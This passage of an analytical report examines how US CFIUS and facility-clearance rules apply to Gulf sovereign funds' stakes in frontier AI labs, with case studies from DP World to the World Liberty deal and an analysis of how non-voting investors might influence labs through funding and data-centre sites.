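| Anthropic | Uncertain since November 2026 | Unlikely | Very likely |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Yes, through rockets | Very probably, through satellites | Very likely |

A company needs to meet only one of these tests, so CFIUS can very likely treat all three labs as TID businesses. But not every foreign stake in a TID business is reviewable.

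### When does an investor have to file?

Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary. But under eCFR's *Substantial interest*, a state investor must file if it is acquiring at least 25% of the votes in a TID business and a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the votes in the investor. The rule also counts indirect holdings. PIF owns HUMAIN, so HUMAIN would meet the 49% test. Kingdom Holding probably would not, because PIF owns far less of it.

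Ownership through several companies can make a large difference. If a state owns 75% of a holding company that owns 51% of an investor, the rule treats the holding company's 51% as 100%, and the state has 75% of the investor. If the holding company owns only 49%, the rule multiplies the two percentages:

75% × 49% = 36.75%

The state is then below the threshold, although it has lost very little practical power.

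For an investment fund, the test depends on who owns the manager. MGX's $49 billion fund meets it if Abu Dhabi owns at least 49% of the company that manages the fund, even if foreign pension funds supplied most of the money.

The 25% threshold applies to votes, not profits, so it is very hard to reach at Anthropic. Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so a state fund would need just over half of them to get 25%. If it bought non-voting Class N shares, it could own a quarter of the company and remain far below the threshold.

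A separate rule requires a filing, whatever the size of the stake, if the investor would gain control or one of the rights listed above and the company would need a licence to export its critical technology to the investor's country. The Treasury adopted this export-licence test in *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), replacing one based on industry codes. Exporting advanced AI chips to the Gulf requires a licence, so a Gulf fund that obtained an observer seat at OpenAI would probably have to file, even with a tiny stake.

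The parties must file at least 30 days before completing the deal, according to eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*. If they don't, they can be fined up to $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a multibillion-dollar stake in a lab, the fine could reach billions of dollars, which would be a serious deterrent.

Gulf money that reaches a lab through an American venture fund is usually exempt from these rules. The exemption applies only if the fund's manager is not a foreign person and has sole charge of the fund, and the Gulf investor has no control over the fund's decisions and no access to the lab's technical secrets. If the manager privately shared those secrets with a Gulf investor, that investor would lose the exemption. In the regulations' example of this case, the investor has to file even though the venture fund does not.

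### Four invented stakes

Suppose a Gulf sovereign fund buys shares in a private lab that is a TID business. The table shows what would happen for four possible stakes.

| Stake | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the fund file? |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, no special rights | No | No |
| 2%, with a board observer | Yes | Only if exporting the lab's critical technology to the fund's country needs a licence |
| 12%, with ordinary votes | Only if the stake could give control | Only if it could give control and the same kind of licence is necessary |
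| 26% of the votes | Very probably | Yes, if CFIUS can review it |

The US government cannot review the fund's 2% stake if it comes without rights, because the fund has neither control nor the access that would make a non-controlling stake reviewable. This is true even though the lab is sensitive and an autocrat chairs the fund. If the fund gets a board observer, the government can review the stake, even if the observer never speaks at a meeting.

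The 12% fund is too large for the passive exemption, but it may not have control. In the example above, an investor with 13% and a director still lacked it. Control would depend on who held the other votes. If they were spread among thousands of small shareholders, a 12% holder might dominate. Anthropic describes itself as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because of the founders' votes, so it would be hard to argue that a 12% investor could decide anything there. A cautious fund would probably file anyway, to avoid a dispute after investing.

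The 26% fund meets the 25% and 49% thresholds, but the duty to file applies only to transactions that CFIUS has the power to review. If a lab's founders or foundation had secure control, the fund could argue that it need not file because its 26% gave it neither control nor any special right. Officials would be unlikely to accept this easily, since the law covers deals that "could" result in control, and the fund could face a very large fine if it didn't file and its argument failed.

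### What changes when a lab is listed?

CFIUS has the same powers over listed companies as over private ones, but it has less to review because most of an early investor's special rights end when the company lists, and new buyers get none. CFIUS therefore almost certainly could not review MGX's purchase in Anthropic's offering, unless MGX privately agreed special rights with the company.

If a fund had an observer seat at a lab while it was private, CFIUS could in principle still examine that investment after the lab goes public. Listing also makes large stakes easier to notice, because of the 5% reporting rule. A state fund buying shares on the market would have to stop and file with CFIUS before its stake reached 25%, if the purchase could give it control.

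### How does a review work?

The parties can submit either a short declaration, which CFIUS has 30 days to assess, or a full notice. A notice starts a review of up to 45 days, which can be followed by an investigation of up to 45 more, plus another 15 in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide whether to act. The process can take about four months, or longer if the parties withdraw and file again. A deal that would give a foreign government control normally goes to an investigation unless senior officials conclude that it poses no threat.

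During the review, officials ask what the investor might do, what weaknesses in the American company it could exploit, and how much harm would follow. They have a lot of discretion because the U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers* does not fully define national security, specifying only that the term includes homeland security and its application to critical infrastructure. Officials can consider that the UAE's national security adviser chairs MGX, or that G42 had ties to China, but they could not use those facts to start a review of a stake that gave MGX no relevant rights.

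If CFIUS finds a risk that conditions could reduce, it can negotiate a mitigation agreement, meaning binding conditions on the investment, or impose conditions itself. For a Gulf stake in a lab, the agreement might:

- prohibit the fund from having a director or observer
- keep model weights and technical information away from the fund's staff
- require the lab to store certain data in the United States
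- appoint a security officer and an outside monitor who report to the government
- require the lab to record its contacts with the fund, or get approval for visits

These conditions work best against risks that someone can observe. A monitor can check who opened a file, but would find it much harder to show that a chief executive chose one data centre site over another to please an investor. The parties can face large fines for breaking an agreement.

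Only the president can prohibit a deal. The president must first find that there is credible evidence the foreign investor might take action that threatens national security, and that other laws would not deal with the threat adequately. Courts cannot review those findings, though a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that a company must be able to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it. Few cases get this far, because investors usually withdraw once they learn that CFIUS will recommend a prohibition.

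### What if nobody files?

CFIUS can open a review itself, even after a deal closes. *Foreign Acquisitions of US Companies* (Mojuyé, 2007) noted that the government could undo a completed deal if the deal later raised security concerns. The president could order a fund to sell its shares. Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, however, it can generally reopen the case only if someone gave it false information or broke a mitigation agreement. A fund with a borderline stake may therefore file voluntarily to protect itself from review by a later administration.

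Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these has happened. The law keeps filings confidential and exempts them from freedom of information requests, and CFIUS does not normally confirm that it is reviewing a particular company. The parties may disclose a review themselves, and a listed company may have to if the outcome matters to its investors. Congress can get information privately, but the public mostly sees yearly totals.

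If there is no public record of a review of MGX's stake in OpenAI, officials may have lacked the power to review it, cleared it, attached conditions to it or never looked at it. Because reviews are confidential, neither a lab's critics nor its defenders can use the lack of a record as evidence. The confidentiality is reasonable, since companies would be reluctant to hand over trade secrets that might become public.

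### A second check for labs with classified contracts

A company that needs access to classified information for its government work must get a facility clearance. Before granting one, the government checks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Unlike a CFIUS review, this check does not depend on a particular deal, and the company must report important changes while it holds the clearance.

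The company must disclose any foreign holding of 5% or more in any class of its shares. MGX's estimated 1.5% to 2% of Anthropic and HUMAIN's 0.23% of SpaceX are both below that. But the threshold applies to each class separately, so if a private lab had many small classes of shares, a fund could own 5% of one while owning much less of the whole company.

The disclosure form also covers foreign directors, debts to foreigners and foreign income. A company must report if a single foreign source provides at least 5% of its revenue, or if all foreign sources together provide at least 30%. These disclosures could reveal leverage that CFIUS would miss. For example, a lab would have to report its relationship with a Gulf government that owned none of its shares but was one of its largest customers.

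The government chooses a remedy according to how much power the foreign shareholder has. A company does not automatically lose its clearance because of a foreign connection.

| Remedy | The foreign shareholder's position | What the remedy does |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Cannot choose a director | The board formally excludes the shareholder from classified information |
| Security control agreement | Can choose a director but does not effectively control the company | Approved American directors oversee security, and the shareholder's director has no access to classified material |
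| Special security agreement | Effectively controls the company | Stricter limits apply, and access to the most sensitive secrets may need separate approval |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | Effectively controls the company | Approved American citizens exercise nearly all the shareholder's votes, while it keeps the profits |

If a Gulf investor held 6% of a company and had no director on its board, the company would probably need only a board resolution. A proxy agreement would be far more disruptive, since the investor would have to give up almost all its say in the company. If the company refused a suitable remedy, the government could suspend its clearance, and the company could lose its classified work.

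This would be a serious threat to SpaceX, which launches military and intelligence satellites. It might matter less to a lab that earns most of its money from businesses and consumers, or one whose models reach classified networks through another contractor with the clearance. The remedies also mainly protect classified information and the contracts that depend on it. A board resolution could keep MGX away from a lab's secret work for the Pentagon but would not stop the lab's executives from consulting MGX about a commercial data centre in Abu Dhabi.

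## How has the United States treated Gulf money in practice?

American officials have usually let Gulf investors buy into sensitive companies, often after the investors gave up votes, board seats or access to technology. No president prohibited any of the five investments in the table. DP World's investment in 2006 met the strongest opposition, although CFIUS had already approved it.

| Deal | Gulf investors' part | Main concern | Outcome |
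|---|---|---|---|
| DP World and American ports, 2006 | Ownership of port terminals | Port security after the 2001 attacks | CFIUS approved it, but DP World agreed to sell after Congress objected |
| SoftBank's Vision Fund, 2018–19 | $60bn of the fund's money | Foreign access to start-ups' technology | SoftBank gave up board seats or technical access |
| G42 and Cerebras, 2024–25 | $335m of shares, later non-voting | Technology reaching China | Cleared in March 2025 |
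| MGX and TikTok's US venture, 2026 | 15% | Chinese control of TikTok | Approved as part of the sale |
| Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery | 38.5% planned, non-voting | Foreign influence over American media | No known CFIUS review by June 2026 |

### DP World's ports

DP World, a port operator owned by the government of Dubai, bought the British company P&O, which ran terminals at six American ports and provided some services at others. CFIUS approved the purchase on 17 January 2006. According to Beisecker's *DP World and U.S. Port Security*, few people noticed the deal until a rival bidder from Singapore dropped out. It then set off what the Congressional Research Service called a "firestorm of criticism". Some members of Congress argued that the country had to rethink the role of foreign investment after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

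Baker (2006), who had overseen the Homeland Security Department's part of the DP World review, told the Senate on 2 March that the review had been thorough. About a week later, DP World announced that it would sell its American operations. The next year Congress rewrote the CFIUS law, partly to get more information about reviews.

CFIUS's approval did not protect DP World from Congress, and the episode gave Gulf funds a reason to prefer stakes that attract less attention. A small holding in an AI lab is a much less obvious political target than a port terminal run by a foreign government's company.

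### The limits on SoftBank

Saudi and Abu Dhabi funds initially committed $60 billion to SoftBank's first Vision Fund, according to Fortune (2023). The Vision Fund bought large stakes in American start-ups, including some working on AI and self-driving cars.

Axios reported in *SoftBank's CFIUS workaround* (2018) that the fund reduced the chance of a review by splitting some investments in two. It bought voting shares worth just under 10% of the company and took the rest as non-voting shares. Once CFIUS had cleared the deal or decided not to review it, SoftBank could convert some or all of the non-voting shares into voting ones. Axios found this structure in a $1.1 billion investment in View, a maker of smart windows, and in several smaller deals.

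Non-voting shares are therefore a weak safeguard if their owner can convert them into voting shares at will. A Gulf fund could not easily use the same method at Anthropic, whose Class N shares generally gain votes only when the holder sells them. The 2018 amendment on non-controlling stakes also made the method less useful.

By April 2019 SoftBank was giving up board seats and sensitive information to get its deals cleared. Its chief operating officer, Marcelo Claure, said in an interview carried by Insurance Journal (2019) that SoftBank could accept this because its business was investing, not running companies. The conditions varied, and SoftBank did get a seat on the board of the self-driving car company Cruise. CFIUS cleared that $2.25 billion investment after assurances that SoftBank would have no access to Cruise's technology, according to Arab News' *US clears SoftBank’s $2.25bn investment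 in GM-backed Cruise*.

By contrast, SoftBank was Uber's largest shareholder, with 16%, but it had not completed the CFIUS review it needed to fill its two board seats. Claure said the review had not been a priority, and that SoftBank still had the access it wanted to Uber's executives. A fund with 2% of an AI lab would have less influence than SoftBank had at Uber, but CFIUS would find its conversations with executives just as hard to regulate.

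The reported conditions bound SoftBank as the fund's manager. The Saudi and Abu Dhabi investors invested in the start-ups indirectly, through the fund, and SoftBank's concessions reduced what it could have passed on to those investors.

### Why officials worry about China

American officials' main fear about Gulf partners is that technology will pass through them to China. A company in the Gulf could buy restricted chips and let Chinese customers use them remotely. It could also share technical knowledge with a Chinese supplier, or install Chinese equipment that exposes its data.

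The fear centres on G42, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs along with MGX. G42 built its infrastructure with Chinese companies including Huawei, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a report by Senate Banking Democrats. The report also cites a Financial Times story that intelligence gathered under President Biden indicated China had used technology from the UAE to upgrade its missiles. The Democrats wrote the report to criticise President Trump, and outsiders cannot check the missile claim because the intelligence is secret.

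To get Microsoft's 2024 investment of $1.5 billion cleared, G42 had to cut ties with Huawei and sign a national security agreement with the United States, according to CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025). The US government could demand this because G42 wanted American technology and capital.

G42 also gave up its Chinese investments, but Lunate, another Abu Dhabi firm, took over the fund that held them. Senate Democrats cite reporting that this was an attempt to obscure the ties. The transfer ended G42's ownership of the investments but did much less to separate Abu Dhabi from them.

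The same difficulty affects other funds. *Mideast wealth funds draw greater U.S. scrutiny over China ties*, a 2023 Bloomberg story carried by The Spokesman-Review, reported that Abu Dhabi drew the most scrutiny because a few royals decided its security policy, foreign policy and international investments. CFIUS asked several Gulf funds for their internal books, but they resisted showing full records to a foreign government. Officials have good reason to want those records, since even an ally's company can have a Chinese owner. In an example from CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, CFIUS flagged a German company's plan to buy another German company with American operations because the buyer was a subsidiary of a Chinese investment firm.

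The danger of a Gulf stake in a frontier lab depends on what the investor receives. A fund that sees only financial accounts has no model weights to pass on, even if its chairman also runs a company with Chinese partners. Concern about China is therefore a strong reason to restrict a Gulf investor's technical access, but a weak reason to object to its share of the profits.

### G42 and Cerebras

Such concerns can hold up a deal for a long time, as they did with Cerebras, a Californian company that makes large AI chips. In 2021, G42 bought about 1% of Cerebras for $40 million through an affiliate. It later agreed to buy another $335 million of shares, and the two companies voluntarily notified CFIUS. They then changed the purchase to non-voting shares and withdrew the notice, according to NBC Miami.

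Cerebras said the arrangement no longer needed a review, but CFIUS kept examining it, which delayed the company's planned stock market listing. On 31 March 2025 Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee. Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025) reports that G42 provided more than 80% of Cerebras's revenue. That may be why the switch to non-voting shares did not settle the matter, since the legal definition of control includes power that comes from contracts, and a customer that large can make demands even without votes.

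By December 2025 Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor. G42 was still its biggest customer, though, and Cerebras was planning up to 40 megawatts of computing capacity in Abu Dhabi, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). G42's exit removed the shareholding that CFIUS had been reviewing but left the commercial relationship, which was probably always the larger source of influence. None of the three frontier labs is known to depend nearly as heavily on a Gulf customer.

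### MGX and TikTok

The American government accepted the Abu Dhabi investor MGX as part of a deal to reduce Chinese ownership of TikTok's American business. A 2024 law required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell that business or face a ban, and the government had to approve the sale. In January 2026, MGX, the technology company Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake each acquired 15% of the new American venture, and ByteDance kept just under 20%, according to The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX among top investors in new U.S. TikTok*. A majority-American board oversees data protection, content moderation and cybersecurity.

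MGX's 15% stake in TikTok is about ten times its estimated percentage stake in Anthropic, and TikTok has data on a large part of the American public. Mubadala also has money in Silver Lake, another TikTok investor, so Abu Dhabi's financial interest in TikTok is larger than MGX's 15%.

The 2024 law targeted China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which the United States calls foreign adversaries, but not the UAE. When the US government approved MGX, it judged the investor by its country's alliances and not by how its rulers govern, much as Altman did when he defended the Gulf agreements. That is a reasonable way to keep China from controlling an app, but it offers no protection if the friendly government has its own interest in what Americans see or in the data the app collects about them.

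### The Gulf funds behind Paramount's bid

Paramount's bid for Warner Bros. Discovery shows how much of an American company Gulf states can plan to buy without expecting a CFIUS review. In its December 2025 offer, Paramount named PIF, QIA and L'imad, an Abu Dhabi holding company, among its backers. They would take non-voting shares and give up governance rights, including board seats. Fortune (2025) reported that Paramount had concluded the transaction "will not be within CFIUS’s jurisdiction".

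FilmTake's *Who Owns the New Warner-Paramount?* puts the planned stakes in the combined company at 15.1% for PIF, 12.8% for L'imad and 10.6% for QIA. Together, the three funds would own 38.5% of a company whose businesses would include the news channels CNN and CBS.

Democratic senators objected that investors without board seats might still have informal influence. They wrote in a letter published by Sen. Cory Booker's office that, to their knowledge, CFIUS had not opened a review. The Treasury had answered an earlier request by restating the law, without making the commitments they wanted, according to a later letter from Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office. In June 2026 they asked again for a full review, noting that the three funds were supplying $24 billion (Bloomberg Government's *Paramount-WBD Foreign Stake Needs CFIUS Review, Democrats Urge* (2026)).

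Paramount's legal argument is plausible, because the funds would have no votes and no directors on the board. The senators' worry is also plausible, because a company that has taken $24 billion from three investors may need more money from them later. CFIUS's rules deal much better with formal rights than with influence that comes from a company's need for funding. If Washington accepts a 38.5% stake on these terms, it is unlikely to pursue a fund with 2% of an AI lab and no special rights.

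### Has CFIUS examined a Gulf stake in a frontier lab?

There is no public sign that CFIUS has examined a Gulf stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, but its reviews are confidential, so it may have done so without the public knowing. The public learned about the Cerebras review largely because Cerebras disclosed its CFIUS notice when it prepared to go public.

Anthropic and SpaceX have since listed their shares. Either company would have found it hard to leave a pending review that threatened its ownership or business out of its prospectus, but it could have omitted a review that had ended without publicity. OpenAI has not yet listed, so even this limited check is unavailable for it. The simplest explanation is that MGX, QIA and the other Gulf investors bought shares without the rights that would allow a review. The SoftBank and Paramount cases show that investors know how to structure a purchase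 that way.

### Faster reviews for allied investors

In February 2025 President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy memorandum. In it he promised a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries, provided they kept their distance from China and other adversaries. He also welcomed passive foreign investment and told officials to prefer specific, time-limited mitigation terms to open-ended agreements.

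This gives Gulf funds an incentive to choose between American and Chinese technology. But they need to limit their ties to China only if they want the faster treatment, and a fund buying ordinary shares in a lab usually needs no approval.

The Treasury's main step towards the fast track is the Known Investor Program, announced in May 2025. The programme would let CFIUS collect detailed information about an investor in advance, so that officials would not have to gather it all again for each deal. A pilot began with investors that often file with the committee. In February 2026 the Treasury asked for public comments on its proposal, as described in Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a “Fast Track” CFIUS Known Investor* (2026).

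To qualify under the proposal, an investor would need:

- three CFIUS filings in the previous three years
- another filing expected within a year
- a clean record of complying with CFIUS's requirements

*Trump Administration Proposes CFIUS "Known Investor" Program* (Beahn, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes these terms. Qualifying as a known investor does not guarantee approval of a deal or remove a duty to file, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Investors in the pilot had to complete a longer questionnaire than CFIUS normally requires. The law firm Freshfields wrote that the pilot in its current form "resembles political theater" but that the programme could become a real improvement.

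The programme was still a pilot in September 2026. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury's assistant secretary for investment security, expected it to start early in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

The eligibility terms favour investors that already go through reviews, so they probably suit a large fund such as Mubadala better than one that structures its purchases to avoid CFIUS. The programme would make little difference to the kind of holdings MGX and QIA appear to have in the labs. It could matter if either fund later wanted a board observer or a much larger stake, because officials would then be reviewing an investor they had already examined. That could make the review better informed as well as quicker, depending on how willing officials were to reject a favoured investor.

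### The World Liberty stake

The main reason to doubt that willingness is a deal involving World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company whose co-founders include President Trump's three sons and two sons of his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for a reported $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later.

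Under the reported terms, Trump family entities were to receive $187 million, and two senior executives with positions at G42 took two of World Liberty's five board seats, according to a letter from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. The deal therefore connected the president's family to G42 and put it in business with the sheikh, who chairs the main Gulf investor in frontier labs.

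MGX itself later did business that benefited World Liberty. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use USD1, World Liberty's digital currency, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. USD1 is a stablecoin, so each coin is supposed to stay worth one dollar, and the issuer can earn interest on the dollars backing it. A 4% return on $2 billion would be $80 million a year. Senate Banking Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that about $30 million of that would go to the Trump family.

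Senators Warren and Kim asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs CFIUS, whether the World Liberty deal had needed a review, whether anyone had filed, and whether CFIUS had fast-tracked it. They also asked about any discussions with the president. They wrote that CFIUS appeared not to have reviewed the deal or even known about it. They set a deadline of 5 March 2026, and no Treasury answer is public.

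A 49% stake with two of five directors could well amount to legal control, so CFIUS could probably have reviewed it. It is less certain whether the buyer had to file, because a company that a senior official owns personally might fall outside the filing rule for state investors. The distinction between personal and state ownership may mean little in practice in a country where the same royals run the government and large private businesses.

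### Is there evidence of a bargain?

The two sides agree that a deal took place but disagree about whether it affected policy. World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, defended the investment as best for the company, called any connection with chip policy "100% false", and said that Trump and Witkoff had no role in the deal. The White House counsel, David Warrington, said that Trump had no involvement in business deals that would affect his constitutional duties. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026), a White House spokesperson said that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children.

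The Democrats' report lists ten actions the administration later took that benefited the UAE, including the Cerebras clearance, the Known Investor pilot, access to advanced chips and MGX's stake in TikTok. The UAE had lobbied for faster CFIUS reviews, and its officials welcomed the pilot.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty |
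| February 2025 | Trump announces a fast track for allied investors |
| March 2025 | CFIUS clears G42's investment in Cerebras |
| May 2025 | MGX's use of USD1 becomes public, and the Treasury announces the Known Investor pilot |
| January 2026 | MGX acquires 15% of TikTok's American venture |

This sequence is suspicious, but each event has another possible explanation. The Cerebras review began before Trump took office, and G42 had by then switched to non-voting shares. The fast track was meant for investors from many allied countries. The administration argued publicly that the chip agreements would keep Gulf states away from China. The payments to the Trump family and the policies that helped the UAE are documented or widely reported, but the claim that one was exchanged for the other is an inference. No public document or witness shows that anyone offered or asked for such an exchange.

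Robert Weissman of the watchdog group Public Citizen, a critic of the deal, accepted that Trump might have made the same decision on chips without the money. "But we’ve got no way to know that," he said in Atlanta Black Star's *Trump Acts Clueless When Reporter Corners Him on Corruption* (2026). He also pointed to opposition within the government to what the president approved. That opposition strengthens the case for investigating the decision, but officials often disagree about exports for reasons unrelated to corruption.

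### A reviewer with a family interest

The conflict of interest is a problem even if there was no bargain. If CFIUS recommended blocking an MGX investment in a lab, the final decision would belong to the president, whose family business had taken money from a company linked to MGX's chairman. The president can also fire the Treasury secretary, who chairs CFIUS, so officials might hesitate to recommend a block even if nobody told them to.

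The White House's answer about the trust does not remove this problem, because a trust run by the president's children can keep him out of daily business, but he can still know who has invested and benefit from the company's success. When reporters asked about the stake in February 2026, Trump said, "I don’t know about it" (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026)). He may not have known about the stake when his family made the deal, but by November he had been hearing questions about it for nine months. That month he confirmed that he co-owned World Liberty but said he knew nothing about its UAE-linked investors (IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026)).

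The conflict probably had little effect on MGX's purchases of shares in the labs. MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024, under Biden, and its later purchases needed no favour from CFIUS if they carried no special rights. It would matter much more if MGX sought a board seat or a large stake, or if the government had to decide whether a lab's dealings with Abu Dhabi were safe.

World Liberty's lawyers told a federal court in an August 2026 filing that part of its ownership leads to the UAE, according to WLFireside's *State of WLFI* (2026). The newsletter is hostile to the company, but the disclosure came from World Liberty itself. Congress may soon be able to find out more, because Democrats won both chambers in November and will be able to subpoena records and witnesses when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Later in November, a Democratic lawmaker again questioned the deal's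 timing, and the company and the White House again denied any conflict, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). The new committees could also ask the Treasury whether CFIUS has ever reviewed a Gulf stake in a frontier lab, though confidentiality rules might keep the answer from the public.

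## Can a shareholder without votes still change what a lab does?

MGX's shares carry few votes at Anthropic and no say over OpenAI's board, and American officials probably had no power to review most of its purchases. A state can still influence a lab without voting, and six ways seem plausible: funding, computing sites, government contracts, pressure through Washington, inside information, and stakes in rival labs. Roll (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy*, argues that the Saudi, Emirati and Qatari funds can advance their governments' foreign policy as well as their economies, and points to people who hold positions in both the funds and the governments. That is a good reason to look for such influence, but it has to be shown separately for each lab.

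### Threatening to skip the next round

A fund that threatens to skip a lab's next funding round has leverage only if the lab needs the money soon, cannot get it elsewhere, and believes the fund would give up an investment it expects to profit from.

Suppose a private lab needs $50 billion and other investors have promised $42 billion. A state fund offers the last $8 billion in return for a favour, such as building a data centre in the fund's country. If the lab refuses, it will be short $8 billion, less whatever more the other investors would put in.

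A missing dollar costs the lab less than a dollar, because the lab keeps the shares it would have sold. Suppose it costs 25 cents, because the lab has to order chips later and loses some customers. The lab should then refuse any favour that costs it more than:

25% × ($8 billion − what others would add)

| Others would add | Lab raises without the fund | Shortfall | Most the favour can cost the lab |
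|---|---|---|---|
| All $8bn | $50bn | $0 | $0 |
| Half, $4bn | $46bn | $4bn | $1bn |
| Nothing | $42bn | $8bn | $2bn |

The fund offers the same $8 billion in every row, but its bargaining power goes from nothing to $2 billion.

"Nothing" usually means nothing at the current price. If the lab would be worth $1 trillion after the round, $50 billion buys 5% of it. If the lab accepts a valuation of $980 billion instead, it has to sell about 5.1%, which costs the existing owners about $1 billion. If that discount attracted another $8 billion, the lab would not need to grant the fund a favour that cost more than $1 billion, even in the last row.

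The fund would have more power if its departure frightened other investors. If another $4 billion left with it, the lab would be short by $12 billion. Other investors are most likely to follow when the fund is leading the round or has invested many times before, as MGX has in OpenAI. But if the fund expected the shares to rise by half, carrying out its threat to leave would cost it $4 billion in expected profit.

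The example assumes that the fund supplies a high share of the round, 16%. If MGX put about $2 billion into OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026, it supplied less than 2%.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

Anthropic used to depend heavily on its next funding round. Before the listing, the investment data firm PitchBook calculated in *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) that Anthropic had deployed $126.8 billion of capital and had not yet generated any free cash flow (the money left after running costs and investments) overall. A company in that position has to keep its investors willing to invest again.

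The listing left Anthropic with about $117 billion. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. The new money would cover those and leave about $46 billion, before counting revenue. Anthropic can also now sell more shares on the stock market, where Bloomberg reported orders for nearly seven times the shares on offer. A Gulf fund that threatened to withhold $8 billion would have very little power over Anthropic in these conditions.

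This may not last. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all of it on computing, and $117 billion is only 13% of that. Google and AMD provided $12.5 billion of the money raised by buying shares, but this counted toward financing they had already promised Anthropic. If revenue grew more slowly than Anthropic expects, it would need investors again within a few years.

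Anthropic's suppliers are also better placed than any Gulf fund to apply this kind of pressure. Zinner notes that their contracts set the conditions for drawing financing and the consequences of unpaid rent, though he has no evidence that a supplier has used those terms to pressure Anthropic. According to PitchBook, Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest shareholders and also the companies through which it does the most business.

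OpenAI is closer to the last row of the table. In October it was talking to MGX and the American investment firm BlackRock about a $30 billion round, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). By December it was seeking only $20 billion and had raised little more than half of that. It had also lowered its asking valuation, which costs the existing owners about $2 billion on a sale of that size.

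Altman flew to Abu Dhabi in early November, during this fundraising, and signed several agreements with its government and state companies. Regional funds were reportedly discussing whether to join the round (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). This is the closest thing to public evidence of investors using funding as leverage, but it is weak because Abu Dhabi was the customer in at least some of the deals, and OpenAI would presumably have wanted the business even if it had needed no investment.

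Better evidence that Gulf investors can influence a lab without votes would be OpenAI reversing a decision at its own expense shortly before a Gulf fund invested. If a lab openly refused a Gulf government's request and still received that government's money, that would be evidence against such influence. Neither has happened publicly.

### Computing sites and electricity

A host government's control of permits and electricity gives it leverage over a lab only if the lab needs that site's capacity and could not quickly replace it elsewhere. The leverage grows after construction because the lab cannot easily move buildings and power lines.

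Stargate UAE, the most important site so far, is a planned 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI within G42's 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42's data centre company has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and started preparing them for use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. In June the UAE's embassy projected 500 megawatts by the end of 2026, so the campus appears to be behind that schedule.

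The site gives Abu Dhabi modest leverage at this size. The campus will cost about $30 billion, compared with $500 billion for Stargate, the data centre venture that OpenAI announced with SoftBank and Oracle. Patterson notes in *Disappearing Gulf Capital* that MGX is also a partner in Stargate. If OpenAI lost 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi, it would have to slow some work or rent capacity elsewhere, but several gigawatts would be much harder to replace.

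A full-sized campus would also compete with Emirati homes and factories for electricity. It could use a quarter as much power as the whole UAE does now, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The government might therefore have to ration the campus's electricity, even if it had no political motive. A lab that wanted to avoid the cuts would need the goodwill of the officials who decided, which would give them influence over the lab even if they made no threats.

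Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN announced in November 2025 that it would build a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI. The announcement also covered the use of xAI's Grok chatbot across the kingdom, The Circuit reported. Within months, HUMAIN invested $3 billion in xAI. The data centre agreement came first, so HUMAIN did not need shares to get it, though the two sides may already have been discussing an investment.

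MGX's campus in France works differently, because MGX is an owner there and the French government controls the permits. MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the French lab Mistral plan up to 3 gigawatts of capacity, and Mistral will get priority access, Varghese reports. Priority access is valuable when computing capacity is scarce, and a data centre's owners can grant it to one lab and not another. MGX has also completed its purchase of Aligned Data Centers and committed $5 billion more to expand it. MGX could in principle favour some labs over others as a landlord in the United States, within the limits of its contracts.

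No public report describes a Gulf host cutting a lab's power or withholding a permit to get its way. Doing so even once would alarm the host's other tenants, and Abu Dhabi needs tenants to fill 5 gigawatts of capacity. The sites would be less of a worry if labs kept enough spare capacity elsewhere to leave, and much more of one if a lab came to rely on the Gulf for a large part of its training.

### Government contracts and adapted products

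A large customer can ask a lab to change its product. Governments ask for unusual changes because they make laws as well as buying software, and a lab that refuses could lose both a contract and access to the country.

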